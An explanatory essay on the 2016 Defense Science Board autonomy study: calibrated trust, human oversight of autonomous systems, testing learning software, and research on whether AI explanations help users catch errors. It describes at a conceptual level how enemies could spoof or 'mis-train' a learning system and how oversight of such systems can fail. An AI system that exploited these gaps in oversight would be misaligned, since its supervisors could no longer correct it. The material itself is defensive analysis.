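# The 2016 Defense Science Board study's argument on trust in autonomous systems

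## The study and its central claim about trust

The Defense Science Board was a panel of outside experts that advised the leaders of the US Department of Defense (DoD) on science and technology. The department created it in 1956 on the recommendation of the Hoover Commission, which reviewed the organization of the federal government. According to the board's *History of the DSB*, it had up to forty members and worked through task forces, in which some members joined other specialists to study a question from the department and report their findings and recommendations. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The department, by then called the Department of War, announced the merger in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

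In November 2014 the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics asked the Defense Science Board what scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered wider use of autonomous systems in war. Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, led the study. Their panel finished gathering information in August 2015, and the Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* came out in June 2016.

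The study contains 26 recommendations. Eleven apply across the department and cover how it designs, buys, tests and governs autonomous systems, trains people to work with them, and counters an enemy's. Ten propose demonstrations, such as unmanned submarines that hunt for sea mines and software that finds urgent intelligence in captured media. The other five are longer-range research challenges, such as producing a new air-attack plan within an hour of developing the targets. The main planning step alone took twelve hours at the time. The need for trust shaped many of the eleven department-wide recommendations, which David and Nielsen, in their cover memo, put well ahead of any single program in importance and urgency.

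### What the Board meant by autonomy

The Defense Science Board treated autonomy as the delegation of a decision to an authorized entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. In the systems it studied, that entity is a software algorithm.

The Board considered a system automated, not autonomous, if it follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to compose and select its own courses of action toward a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An aircraft that flies a fixed list of waypoints is automated, while one that works out a new route when a storm blocks the old one, within the airspace its commanders allow, is autonomous. The Board added that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it sometimes wrote of autonomous "capabilities" instead of autonomous systems.

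The Board's definition of autonomy includes both autonomy "in motion", which covers vehicles and robots, and autonomy "at rest", which covers software that plans or gives expert advice. The Board also held that the great majority of possible military uses were non-lethal, although public skepticism centered almost entirely on weapons.

The distinction between automated and autonomous systems matters for trust because people have to evaluate them differently. A tester can check an automated system by comparing what it did with what its rules required. The designers of an autonomous system deliberately leave some decisions to the machine, so the people responsible for it have to judge in advance how well it will choose in situations that nobody specified.

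### Trust and trustworthiness

The Board distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is how dependably a system does what it should, and avoids what it should not do, in given conditions. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand.

An unmanned submarine might find nearly every mine on flat sand but miss many among rocks. Its trustworthiness would then be high over sand and low among rocks, whatever anyone thinks of it. A commander who sends ships through a rocky channel based only on the submarine's search has over-trusted it, while one who sends divers to search a sandy channel again has under-trusted it and risked the divers needlessly. Calibrated trust here means relying on the submarine over sand and checking its work among rocks, so the commander needs to know which kind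 of seabed it has searched.

Improving an autonomous system does not ensure that people will rely on it appropriately. Crews may refuse to use an improved autonomous submarine, or a persuasive demonstration over sand may lead them to trust it too much on a later mission among rocks. The Defense Science Board therefore listed two needs, to build trust in autonomous systems and to improve their trustworthiness. It said that commanders, designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the American public need to trust these systems, as well as operators. These groups need different information. An operator has to know whether the machine is working properly now, while a lawmaker is more likely to ask whether the Defense Department should field it.

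### Why commercial success was not enough

By 2015 companies were using autonomy on a large scale, and the Defense Science Board described their successes at length. Amazon had bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. Mining companies ran excavating and hauling vehicles with precise satellite positioning and obstacle detection. The Board gave three reasons why the military could not borrow much of this experience to answer worries about trust.

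Companies can often arrange the environment to suit the machine. A warehouse owner, for example, can map the floor and decide what moves across it. Military units usually have to operate in places they have had no chance to map or simplify.

Companies can also give the easy parts of a problem to a machine and leave the hard parts to people until the technology improves. This may be difficult or impossible in contested territory, where a machine may be sent because people cannot safely go, and where they may be unable to stay in contact with it.

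Finally, commercial systems rarely face an intelligent adversary trying to defeat them. An enemy can deceive a military system, attack it, or build technology specifically to counter it. It can also try to make the system more likely to harm civilians or friendly troops. Reliable service in a warehouse is little evidence of how a system will behave under that kind of pressure.

This last contrast is the least clear-cut of the three. The Board called cyberspace a "notorious" counterexample, and two of its commercial success stories are from that field. Card companies were screening more than 1,200 transactions a second and identifying fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. Google had cut the number of accounts compromised by spammers by 99.5 percent, using machine-learning classifiers that check who is logging in. Both systems face determined opponents every day. But a phone call can usually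 fix a wrongly blocked payment, while many military errors are permanent. Adversaries and irreversible harm each occur in civilian life, but military systems face them together, often where no person can step in.

The Board wanted the military to adopt commercial technology faster and to use commercial methods of testing software. But it thought the Defense Department could not rely on the confidence that companies had earned in easier conditions.

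### The argument, premise by premise

The executive summary of the Defense Science Board's study calls trust "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy". The supporting argument runs through the whole second chapter and can be set out as five premises, though the study does not number them.

1. The decision to deploy an autonomous system must rest on trust of two kinds: that the system will perform effectively in its intended use, and that using it will not lead to "high-regret, unintended consequences".
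2. Without such trust, the military will not adopt autonomous systems except in extreme cases, such as missions that it cannot perform any other way.
3. Over-trust and under-trust both lead people to misapply a system, whether they misjudge it during design, development or operation.
4. Features of teams that combine people and machines can undercut trust even when engineers have built the system for competence, reliability and integrity. One example is a machine that gives its teammates no view of what it is doing.
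5. Learning systems, whose behavior changes with experience, outgrow the checks that they passed before entering service.

The study's conclusion is that the department must establish trustworthiness at design time, when engineers specify, build and first test a system, and must also give people the means to reassess it at run time, when the system is in use. People or other machines should be able to tell easily whether a deployed system is working reliably and inside its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions in which they can rely on it. If it is not, they need to be able to act.

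It is possible to have one of the two kinds of trust in premise 1 without the other. A system may succeed on almost every mission but, on rare occasions, do something disastrous, such as firing on friendly troops. A good average is weak evidence about events that rare, and a few dozen successful trials may include none of them. This is one reason the Board could not assume that trust would simply accumulate with use.

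Premise 2 is a prediction about institutions, and the evidence for it is mixed. By the Board's count, the department had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its fleet, yet the vast majority of its unmanned systems were remotely operated rather than autonomous. Commanders had clearly accepted aircraft without pilots on board but left most decisions to people. Distrust of autonomy could explain this pattern, but so could immature technology or a slow buying process, and the Board did not try to separate these causes.

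Under Premise 3, over-trust is a danger as well as distrust, and this changes what the department should aim for. If distrust were the only danger, any measure that made crews more willing to use a machine would be progress. Because over-trust is also a danger, a reassuring training course may do harm, and its value depends on whether crews get better at telling good conditions for using the machine from bad ones. The Board's language is not always consistent on this point, since it also wrote of "building" trust, as though more were always better.

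Premises 4 and 5 give separate reasons for reassessment at run time. A machine that never learns can still leave its envelope of competence because the weather changes, an enemy jams its communications, or the mission moves to ground its designers never considered. The machine has not changed since it passed its tests, but the test conditions no longer hold. A learning system itself changes, so even repeating the original tests might give a different result. The Board described variations in trustworthiness during operations as "inevitable". Changing conditions are enough to support that claim, so the argument for run-time checks would stand even if the military never fielded a learning system.

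### What the Board had said in 2012

The Defense Science Board had reached part of this position four years earlier in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from a separate task force. James Shields, a co-chair of that task force, also sat on the 2016 panel. The task force found that commanders and operators did not trust a system's autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. It listed this among the barriers to wider use, along with poor design, badly coordinated research, and the haste with which the services had sent unmanned systems to Iraq and Afghanistan.

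The 2012 task force found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release to the field. The wars had created urgent demand, above all for protection against improvised bombs and for constant surveillance, so the services deployed prototypes, and crews often first learned to use them in combat. This history complicates premise 2, because the services adopted systems without the formal evidence that would justify trust. They did so because of urgency, which is a broader exception than missions that nobody could perform otherwise. But the task force also found that the military was underusing autonomous functions that already worked, including automated takeoff and landing and automatic return to base after a loss of communications.

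The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force recommended research into new test methods, including ways to measure a user's trust in a system and interfaces that make the basis of a machine's decisions clearer. It also recommended training that would "explicitly build trust".

The 2016 study kept most of this and broadened it. The 2012 task force had mainly described a lack of trust among the military's own users. The 2016 study addressed over-trust as well as under-trust, and its goal was for trust to match trustworthiness. It called for assessing trustworthiness throughout a system's life. It also treated learning systems as a much larger part of the problem. The 2012 chapter on testing had focused on machines whose responses to a complex environment nobody could script in advance, and its discussion of machine learning had focused on proven techniques that the military was failing to use.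 The 2016 study also made a separate recommendation on cybersecurity, which the 2012 task force had lacked the resources to examine thoroughly.

### The evidence behind the claim

The 2016 Defense Science Board study drew on briefings, examples from industry and the military, published research, and the judgment of its more than fifty members, but it ran no experiment. The briefings began in early 2015, and the speakers included Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work, officials from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the Pentagon's research arm), and specialists from NASA and IBM. The members included retired generals and admirals, university and laboratory scientists, and employees of Amazon, Google, Boeing and Lockheed. They had a great deal of practical knowledge, though several of those employers also stood to gain from wider military use of autonomy.

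Panel member Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, co-wrote two of the works the panel cited on trust. One is the source for its statement that trust is "complex and multidimensional", and the other for its account of what a machine's teammates need to see, foresee and control. This does not make the ideas wrong, but these citations are not an independent check on the panel's judgment.

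Some of the premises depend on that judgment more than others. Almost by definition, a learning system can come to behave in ways its first tests did not cover. The extent to which distrust slows adoption is a factual question, and the panel reported no survey of commanders and no comparison of systems the services had accepted with systems they had turned down. It planned to gather experience afterward. Citing the tight budget, David and Nielsen recommended no major new programs. They instead proposed the ten demonstrations, partly to build trust among the troops and partly as pilots the department could use to refine the eleven department-wide recommendations.

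## What people need to know about the machine

People can reassess an autonomous system during use only if they can find out enough about it. The Defense Science Board listed six barriers to trust in teams of people and machines. One is that some systems keep learning, which is mainly a problem for testing. The other five limit the information people and machines can get about each other.

### Barriers and remedies

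A person can often guess how a colleague will judge a scene because both see roughly the same things. A machine may use sensors and data that its human teammates lack, so it may start from different assumptions about the situation. Its calculations may also differ greatly from human reasoning, particularly if it uses deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples. The Board proposed making the machine's picture of the situation and its decisions traceable, both during a mission and in an investigation afterward. It also wanted the machine to explain to the operator what it was doing and why, and the operator to be able to clarify a vague order or tell the machine that the situation had changed.

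Another barrier to trust is a machine's weak awareness of itself and its surroundings. The Board used "self-awareness" to cover anything from measuring the battery to detecting that conditions have moved outside the range the designers assumed. Awareness of the surroundings includes noticing ice on a wing, jammed communications, or "spoofing", in which an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals. The Board proposed that a system monitor its own health and environment, compare them with the limits of its competence, and warn its teammates when it has passed those limits or is about to. Engineers could write fixed limits into the software, or have the system run a simulation during the mission to guide its behavior inside and outside them. The Board leaned toward simulation because the limits depend on the situation and can change.

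An operator and a machine may also have different goals without the operator realizing it. According to the Board, this happened in many of the 1990s airliner accidents that involved automation. The crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the flight management computer was executing a go-around, that is, abandoning the landing and climbing away. Better training can teach pilots what the computer will do, but the Board thought future autonomous systems might also need more information about what the operator was trying to achieve. It suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together, so that each learns what to expect from the other. It also proposed giving human teammates a history of the machine's training and experience, much as a new unit uses a service member's record and rank to judge what to expect.

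Accurate information is of little use if it arrives too slowly. The Board warned that pointing and clicking with a mouse can delay coordination in urgent or dangerous situations. It recommended interfaces that use ordinary language or display complex situations more clearly.

### The four properties

The remaining barrier is a lack of observability, predictability, directability and auditability. A machine is observable if its teammates can see the relevant facts about its state and actions, and predictable if they can anticipate what it will do next. It is directable if its teammates can intervene in time to correct or stop it. It is auditable if it keeps an unalterable, understandable record of why it acted as it did.

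All of these except auditability come from a method for designing robots that work with people. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the idea that teammates depend on each other, and that each form of help creates new needs. In its example, a blind person needs a guide dog to find a safe path, but then also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A designer should trace such needs through a whole task and then decide who must be able to see, foresee or influence what.

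Johnson and colleagues defined observability, predictability and directability more broadly than the Board did. They wanted people to be observable and predictable to the robot as well, and they counted advice and warnings as direction, whereas the Board's definition of directability concentrates on correcting or stopping the machine. Johnson and colleagues also advised designers to provide only as much of each property as the task's teamwork requires, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

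They illustrated the method with their results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition with 26 teams from eight countries. A competition can show that a design works, but not how much any one property contributed. They wanted people and robots to work well together and were not studying calibrated trust. The Board went further and treated the same properties as conditions for trust.

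### A mine hunter out of contact

One of the Board's ten proposed demonstrations was a three-year program, at $60 million a year, for undersea minehunting vehicles. The Navy already used such vehicles to search, but operators had to process the data, and a crew had to enter the minefield to destroy any mines they found. In the proposed program, a vehicle would identify likely mines itself and request confirmation from a remote operator. That confirmation depends on a communication link, which an enemy would try to cut.

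Suppose an autonomous underwater vehicle is searching a channel in parallel lanes and surfaces every hour to report and take a satellite fix. An enemy jams its radio link and broadcasts false satellite signals that place it 300 meters east of its true position. The software steers west to compensate. The vehicle then searches the wrong strip of seabed, and its chart marks the intended strip as clear.

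The crew loses observability when the link fails, and restoring the link would not fully restore observability, because the display would show the vehicle where it was supposed to be. To detect the error, the crew would need to see that the satellite fix conflicted with an independent estimate of position based on the vehicle's speed and heading. The Board's cybersecurity advice included checks of this kind, which compare sensor readings with a baseline and alert the operator to possible spoofing.

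A crew can still predict what a vehicle will do after losing contact with it. If the vehicle always heads for an agreed meeting point after two hours without a link, the crew knows where to send a boat. A simulation can also help, as in a robotics competition the Board described, where operators could watch a simulated robot when communications were too poor for live updates. In this case, however, the false fix would take the vehicle to a point 300 meters from the boat, while a simulation based on the planned route would show it in the right place.

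The crew might also be able to direct a vehicle it cannot observe. For example, the crew could send a sound signal through the water ordering the vehicle to surface, which would end the search without anyone knowing whether something had gone wrong. Conversely, a vehicle could transmit clear evidence of its own error but accept no new orders until its mission ended.

The audit trail becomes useful once the crew recovers the vehicle. Analysts can work out which lanes to search again if the trail contains both position estimates and the time at which they diverged. If it contains only the position that the software accepted, it will describe a search that never took place, even though no one can tamper with the record. The Board suggested adding a second processor to record inputs and decisions, like the black box in an aircraft. But it listed whether such a record would increase trust as one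 of its difficult questions, and even a perfect record would come too late to help a ship that had already entered the channel.

### The supervisor's role

A warning helps only if someone can act on it. The Board described a long-standing weakness of automation, the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a person busy with another task suddenly has to take control. People are bad at switching their attention this way and diagnosing a complex fault that the automation has been handling. An operator in charge of six mine hunters might have seconds to understand an alarm from one that had needed no attention all day. The Board hoped that explanations and a good prior understanding of the machine's goals and plans would help people adjust faster. It considered both especially important where a person cannot take over at all.

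In one of the study's diagrams, a supervisor "in the loop" confirms normal actions and denies any that fall outside the system's designed constraints or operational context. A supervisor "on the loop" steps in only as needed, and may allow actions outside those bounds to exploit an opportunity. For example, if ships need the channel that night, the supervisor might let a mine hunter search in a stronger current than its designers had planned for.

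Letting a supervisor extend the machine's limits makes the system more flexible, but the supervisor has to make the decision where evidence from testing is weakest. It also goes beyond the usual idea of a person on the loop. The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as the Board summarized it, described supervisors who could intervene and, if necessary, stop an attack. Stopping a machine usually requires only a suspicion that something is wrong. To extend its limits safely, a supervisor has to know why the designers set them and what is likely to happen beyond them, and both are hard to judge for someone who has been out of the loop.

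### Predictability and initiative

The Board wanted machines to be predictable, but it also expected much of their value to come from inferring a commander's intent and acting in ways that nobody had programmed. These aims conflict if predictability means foreseeing each action. They conflict less under the definition that Johnson and colleagues used, in which a teammate is predictable if others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. A mine hunter may choose a surprising route around a wreck, but the crew can still rely on it when planning if it always stays in the channel and never marks unsearched seabed as clear.

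In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) doubted that this kind of reliance would be enough for autonomous weapons. They distinguished trust based on predictability and reliability, which suits ordinary equipment, from a deeper trust based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust requires knowing what something will do and works only in familiar conditions, while thick trust can extend to new ones because it requires knowing why. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because no training can cover every situation in battle.

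An autonomous weapon fits neither case well. It can adapt to new conditions and behave in new ways under familiar ones, so soldiers cannot easily know what it will do. It has no human beliefs or desires, so they are also unlikely to know why. Roff and Danks concluded that, at least for systems of the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust. A machine that makes its own plans but does not learn raises the same difficulty. Many definitions of trust in this field describe only the thin kind. For example, *Trusted Partners*, an issue brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, essentially defines trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish "defined tasks and goals".

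The Board could reply that thin trust is enough if the machine can tell when it has left its envelope of competence. People would rely on it inside the envelope and take over outside. This depends on how well machines can recognize unfamiliar conditions. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said that researchers had become very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that such systems were not necessarily good at identifying their context or noticing when it changes. People may also be unable to take over a machine that is out of contact. The Board's reply is most convincing for systems that have a safe fallback, such as a mine hunter that can stop and surface, and weaker for a weapon in the middle of an attack.

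The Board's table of expected capabilities, which gives no dates, placed observability, directability and trust calibration "under defined conditions" in the near term, and mutual predictability and "understanding intent" in the long term. If that forecast was right, people would for some time be able to see and steer machines whose next actions they could not anticipate. This order is awkward for missions without communications, because a crew that can neither see nor steer a machine most needs to be able to predict what it will do.

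For all their theoretical disagreement with the Board, Roff and Danks recommended similar practices. They proposed three routes to trust and suggested that the military might need all of them:

- A specialist "handler" would work with the machine, as a dog handler does with a military dog. The Board proposed no such specialist, but its training history would give any new teammate some of what a handler learns through experience.
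- The machine would train with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. This is close to the Board's joint rehearsal.
- The military would change how it develops and buys these systems, so that everyone understood them and their uses. The Board's mine-hunting program would similarly have had sailors work with developers to learn the vehicle's strengths and limits.

These practices mostly show people how a machine has behaved. They may or may not also reveal anything like its values, and a successful service record may be of little help in predicting how the machine will behave in a situation unlike those it has already handled.

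Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, developed the idea of the handler and questioned whether trust requires a deep understanding of the machine. People trust other people without seeing into their minds, and pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do. Wood argued that trust in machines likewise depends more on familiarity than on transparency, and that regular users can often sense when something is "off".

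Familiarity seems likely to increase trust, but it may not make that trust more accurate. Wood acknowledged that owners are not always better at predicting what their animals will do. Unlike a dog, software can also change its behavior overnight after an update. The Board wanted frequent upgrades, and each could make some of a handler's experience outdated.

### Whether explanations help

The Board also expected "transparent decision logic" in the near term. By 2026, language models could give fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. But those reasons make trust better calibrated only if they help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

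Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a short explanation of the advice. Participants followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

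Explanations therefore made participants agree with the AI more often, without making them measurably better at spotting its mistakes. Their decisions improved slightly because the AI was usually right. If explanations changed behavior in the same way with a less accurate AI, the benefit would shrink, and decisions would get worse once the AI was right less than about a third of the time. A system under attack could become that unreliable while still producing persuasive explanations.

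Half of the participants also saw the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the technical specifications. This greater observability again led them to follow correct advice more often (74.7 percent, up from 69.8), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.8 percent, down from 41.9). They were more inclined to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Ignoring it did no harm in this experiment, but a crew that ignored a conflict between two estimates of a mine hunter's position would miss the main sign of spoofing. Mishra and colleagues suggested showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

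Crews who train with one machine for months may learn to use its explanations better than members of the public judging used cars. But the result fits earlier research that Mishra and colleagues reviewed, including a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance and explanations did not improve it further.

Giving people the underlying evidence may be more useful than giving them the machine's explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported that people who said they relied more on an AI system tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in how much people used them. It is also unclear whether looking at evidence makes people more cautious or cautious people are more likely to look at it. For a mine hunter, the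 evidence would be sonar images, which take skill to read and are hard to send over a poor connection.

An explanation may also fail to show how the machine reached its decision. In the used-car experiment, the researchers told a language model to give a verdict and argue for it, but they did not test whether the argument matched the computation that produced the verdict. Wood noted that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as systems without them, and that an explanation users find to be wrong may damage trust more than having none. This matters for auditability because the Board wanted a record of the reasoning behind a machine's decisions. A log of sensor readings, position estimates and commands can help investigators reconstruct that reasoning, but they should check any explanation the machine wrote against the log, as they would its other outputs.

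## Testing a system that keeps changing

The Defense Science Board lists systems that learn as the sixth barrier to trust. Their behavior keeps changing after they pass their first tests, so the Board called the Defense Department's existing test methods "inadequate" for them.

### Why existing tests fall short

A learning system's behavior depends on the sequence of inputs it has already received, as well as on the current one. Two mine hunters that were identical when built may classify the same sonar echo differently after one has spent a spring over sand and the other over rocks. Nobody can test every possible history. Even with ten kinds of mission, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of twenty missions.

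Learning software can also find unexpected patterns that lead to different and better answers, so the Board held that there is "no single, known correct answer" to test against. A test that compares this year's output with last year's will flag improvements as well as faults.

Systems that do not learn can also be too complex to test exhaustively. People watch most military systems continuously and correct them when they go wrong, but an autonomous system may have to respond properly to anything it meets while out of contact. The Board judged that conventional testing could not check every possible input.

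Groups of machines create a separate problem, emergent behavior, even if none of the machines learns. Devices that receive similar stimuli may act together in ways that none would alone. Designers often want this, as when a swarm spreads out to cover an area. The Board wanted testers to ensure that the desired coordination occurs and that nobody can induce harmful coordination. For example, if each mine hunter in a group keeps a fixed distance from its neighbors, an enemy who lures one off course may divert them all. Testing each vehicle separately could miss this weakness.

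The Board called for research on both problems. For learning systems, it suggested starting from how the military qualifies people, since people also learn and others still trust them. The comparison has limits. An examiner can infer a good deal from a short driving test because drivers share eyesight, common sense and a fear of crashing. A machine that passes the same test may still fail in ways no human driver would.

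### The proposed method

The Board's alternative combines simulation with live trials:

1. Engineers build a simulation of the system and its surroundings early, while they are still settling the requirements.
2. Testers run thousands of random but realistic scenarios and measure statistically how well the system meets the required standard.
3. They try the real machine in "corner cases", which lie at the extremes of its expected performance, and check that it behaves as the simulation predicted.
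4. Engineers use the results to correct the model and improve the machine, and testers run the cases again.
5. Testing continues after the system enters service, because the system may learn or engineers may modify it.

Israel Aerospace Industries had already used a simulator called Gazebo to run large numbers of digital experiments. The method depends on keeping the simulation accurate, but the Board found that some defense programs built models to compare early designs and then let them fall out of date. The Board also wanted the Defense Department to have full access to the models and data, and to guard them closely, because an enemy could learn from them what the system could and could not do.

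Three of the study's recommendations address testing. Under Recommendation 3, the Defense Department's operational and developmental test offices would create a new approach for software that learns, borrowing from commercial practice where possible. Under Recommendation 4, the wider test community would cover the whole life of every autonomous system, with standards for continuous verification and validation and with tests that include cyberattack and electronic warfare. Under Recommendation 5, the department would use a consistent modeling strategy from the first design through manufacturing, training and operations, and would coordinate the models that buyers and trainers use so that crews train on a simulation that matches the tested machine.

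### What 3,000 clean runs would show

A worked example, not taken from the study, shows how much evidence a large simulation can provide. Suppose testers put a mine hunter through 3,000 simulated searches, and it never marks a mined strip as clear. Suppose also that the runs are independent and representative of the conditions the vehicle will meet in service.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, this is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or just under 5 percent. A higher failure rate would make a clean test even less likely, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

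Live trials alone could not show that a system's failure rate is low enough. Thirty searches at sea without a failure would show only that the rate was below about 10 percent, and even 0.1 percent may be too high for some uses. At a 0.1 percent failure rate, a fleet making 1,000 searches a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure that year.

The bound does not hold if the simulation is wrong. Suppose the vehicle never fails over sand but fails in 5 percent of searches over rock, and the simulation includes rock in only 1 percent of its runs. The simulated failure rate is then 0.05 percent, and there is a 22 percent chance that none of the 3,000 runs fails. In a real channel with 30 percent of searches over rock, the vehicle would fail 1.5 percent of the time, fifteen times the supposed limit.

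Live tests of corner cases can help catch such errors. Thirty sea trials over the channel's real mix of sand and rock would have a 36 percent chance of producing at least one failure, compared with 79 percent for thirty trials over rock alone. But testers would first have to suspect that rock was a problem. They would also learn more by comparing measurements, such as the distance at which the sonar detects a mine, than by counting failures, because a mismatch can show up even in trials that succeed.

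The bound also stops applying if the system updates itself. If the vehicle learned to ignore faint echoes after a month of false alarms, the 3,000 runs would no longer be good evidence, because they tested a version that responded to those echoes. Testers could repeat the runs for each new version if the vehicle updated once a month, but this would be impractical if it updated mid-mission. They could instead simulate 3,000 service lives, each with a different series of missions, and test the vehicle that results from each. If none failed, the tests would put a bound on the learning process itself, as long as real service lives resembled the simulated ones.

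The bound applies to the average failure rate when inputs are sampled at random. An adversary who chooses the inputs can push the failure rate above it, even if the simulation is accurate and the software never changes. Suppose one arrangement of debris hides a mine from the vehicle and occurs naturally in one search in 10,000. It has a 74 percent chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs. An enemy who discovers it can hide every mine that way, and the failure rate in that channel could approach 100 percent.

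An enemy may also be able to create the weakness in a learning system. The Board warned that adversaries could "mis-train" a machine by presenting it with misleading circumstances. They might litter a channel with harmless mine-shaped objects until the vehicle learned to ignore that shape, and then lay real mines.

### Testing on board

The Board also proposed building some of the test equipment into the machine. In a conventional system, an "in-line" processor drives the displays and the system's actions. Some systems, including the Navy's Aegis combat system, have an additional "on-line" processor that can try out a new function and show operators its effect before the function controls anything. This processor can also rehearse missions, check whether commands are valid, and record inputs and decisions for investigators.

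This arrangement avoids part of the simulation problem, because the new software can take its inputs from real missions. It works best for software that only classifies or advises. If the old software steers right around a wreck and the new software would have steered left, the recording cannot show what the vehicle would have encountered on the left.

A robot can also carry its own simulator and run each series of commands through it before acting. If the predicted outcome breaks a set of operating rules, the robot does not carry out the commands. This could stop malicious orders as well as honest mistakes. The Board added that if the simulator predicts that the robot will be compromised, it can trigger the erasure of important data so that an enemy cannot reverse-engineer the system. But the check depends on accurate information. A mine hunter with a false satellite fix would start its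 simulation from the wrong place, and an order that took it out of the channel might pass.

### A loop instead of a line

The Board drew a weapon's life as a loop, while developers usually treat it as a line that runs from requirements through design, building and testing to fielding. In the loop, experiments and ideas about how to fight with the system lead to requirements, design, development, testing, training, operations and maintenance, and experience from each round shapes the next. The drawing puts a ring of modeling and simulation around the whole loop and a ring of red teaming around that.

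A red team is an independent group that attacks a system or plan as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. The Board wanted red teams to start with the concept, when the department can still drop a bad idea cheaply, and to return as the simulations become more detailed. They would look for vulnerabilities to ordinary weapons and jamming, and to subtler attacks, such as false sensor signals and hidden malicious code. They would keep working after the system is fielded, because changing software creates openings that nobody can find in advance. This is the study's main response to the adversary in the example above, since a red team also searches for the worst case. But a red team's failure to find weaknesses does not establish how often the system will fail, and a more skillful enemy may still succeed.

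Red teams need detailed knowledge of the system and its mission, so they must work closely with the program whose assumptions they are challenging. The Board accepted that secrecy would spread this expertise across many programs, and it proposed a professional community through which the programs could share methods.

A system that keeps changing does not fit the way the Defense Department divides its testing. Developmental testers help engineers find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testers later judge whether troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. The Board contrasted this with commercial practice, in which developers release the core functions early, collect users' reactions, and add and test further functions in small steps. Software developed this way is never finished, so developmental testers have no final version to hand to operational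 testers. The Board therefore wanted evaluation to continue within the operational community. Operators would use test techniques in routine training and help shape their weapons, rather than expect them to "just work."

The division has a purpose that the study hardly discusses. Developers and users who have spent years shaping a system may want it to succeed, and an outside evaluator guards against over-trust. Recommendation 3 kept such an evaluator involved by giving the leading role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Continuous testing can still be independent, but someone needs the authority to withdraw a fielded system that fails a later test, and Recommendations 3 to 5 do not assign that authority to anyone.

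### From warehouses to combat

The Board proposed trying these methods first on logistics software that decides how to fill orders from stock in several places. Several plans may be acceptable, but testers can score each on urgency, packing and transport, and experienced planners can quickly spot a bad one. Developers could release the basic ordering function first and later add one that anticipates needs, for example by sending supplies ahead of bad weather. A synthetic environment would present scenarios, including ones with human mistakes, and track whether the software's plans got better or worse. If users found an update unacceptable, developers would restore the previous version.

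Logistics is a sensible place to learn how to test software that has no single right answer. Success there would be weaker evidence about combat, where good performance is harder to define and takes longer to measure. A supply clerk soon finds out that a shipment is late, but a crew may not find out that its mine hunter missed a mine until a ship hits it. If no ship does, the mistake may never enter the data. Judging an attack plan is harder still, because evaluators have to consider what the enemy did and what would have happened under a different plan. Developers can restore the old software after a mistaken strike, but they cannot undo the strike. The Board recognized that other applications would be "more difficult to test and evaluate", and it expected logistics to provide lessons for them. Lessons about managing frequent releases are more likely to transfer than lessons about measuring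 success.

Recommendation 1, which covers all software-dominated systems, raises a different difficulty. It includes early budgeting for tests and data, red teaming at every stage, and a modular design whose parts engineers can improve separately. It would also allow upgrades without full regression testing, in which testers rerun earlier tests on the whole system to see whether a change has broken anything. Requiring full regression testing for every upgrade could make frequent upgrades too slow and expensive.

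Retesting only the changed module is safe only if the change has little effect on the others. Suppose engineers give a mine hunter a better sonar classifier that flags twice as many suspicious objects. The unchanged route planner sends the vehicle to inspect each one, and the battery runs out halfway up the channel. Both modules would pass their own tests. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten modules with three versions each make 59,049 combinations. Learning adds to the problem because a module's behavior can change without anyone installing a new version.

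The Board was cautious about modularity, saying that it "holds the promise" of upgrades with little adverse effect elsewhere. Its emphasis on simulation suggests a compromise in which engineers would rerun the whole system through thousands of simulated cases after every upgrade, which is relatively cheap, and save live tests for the changed module and the modules that depend on it. The engineers would still miss interactions that the simulation did not model.

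### What the department has done since

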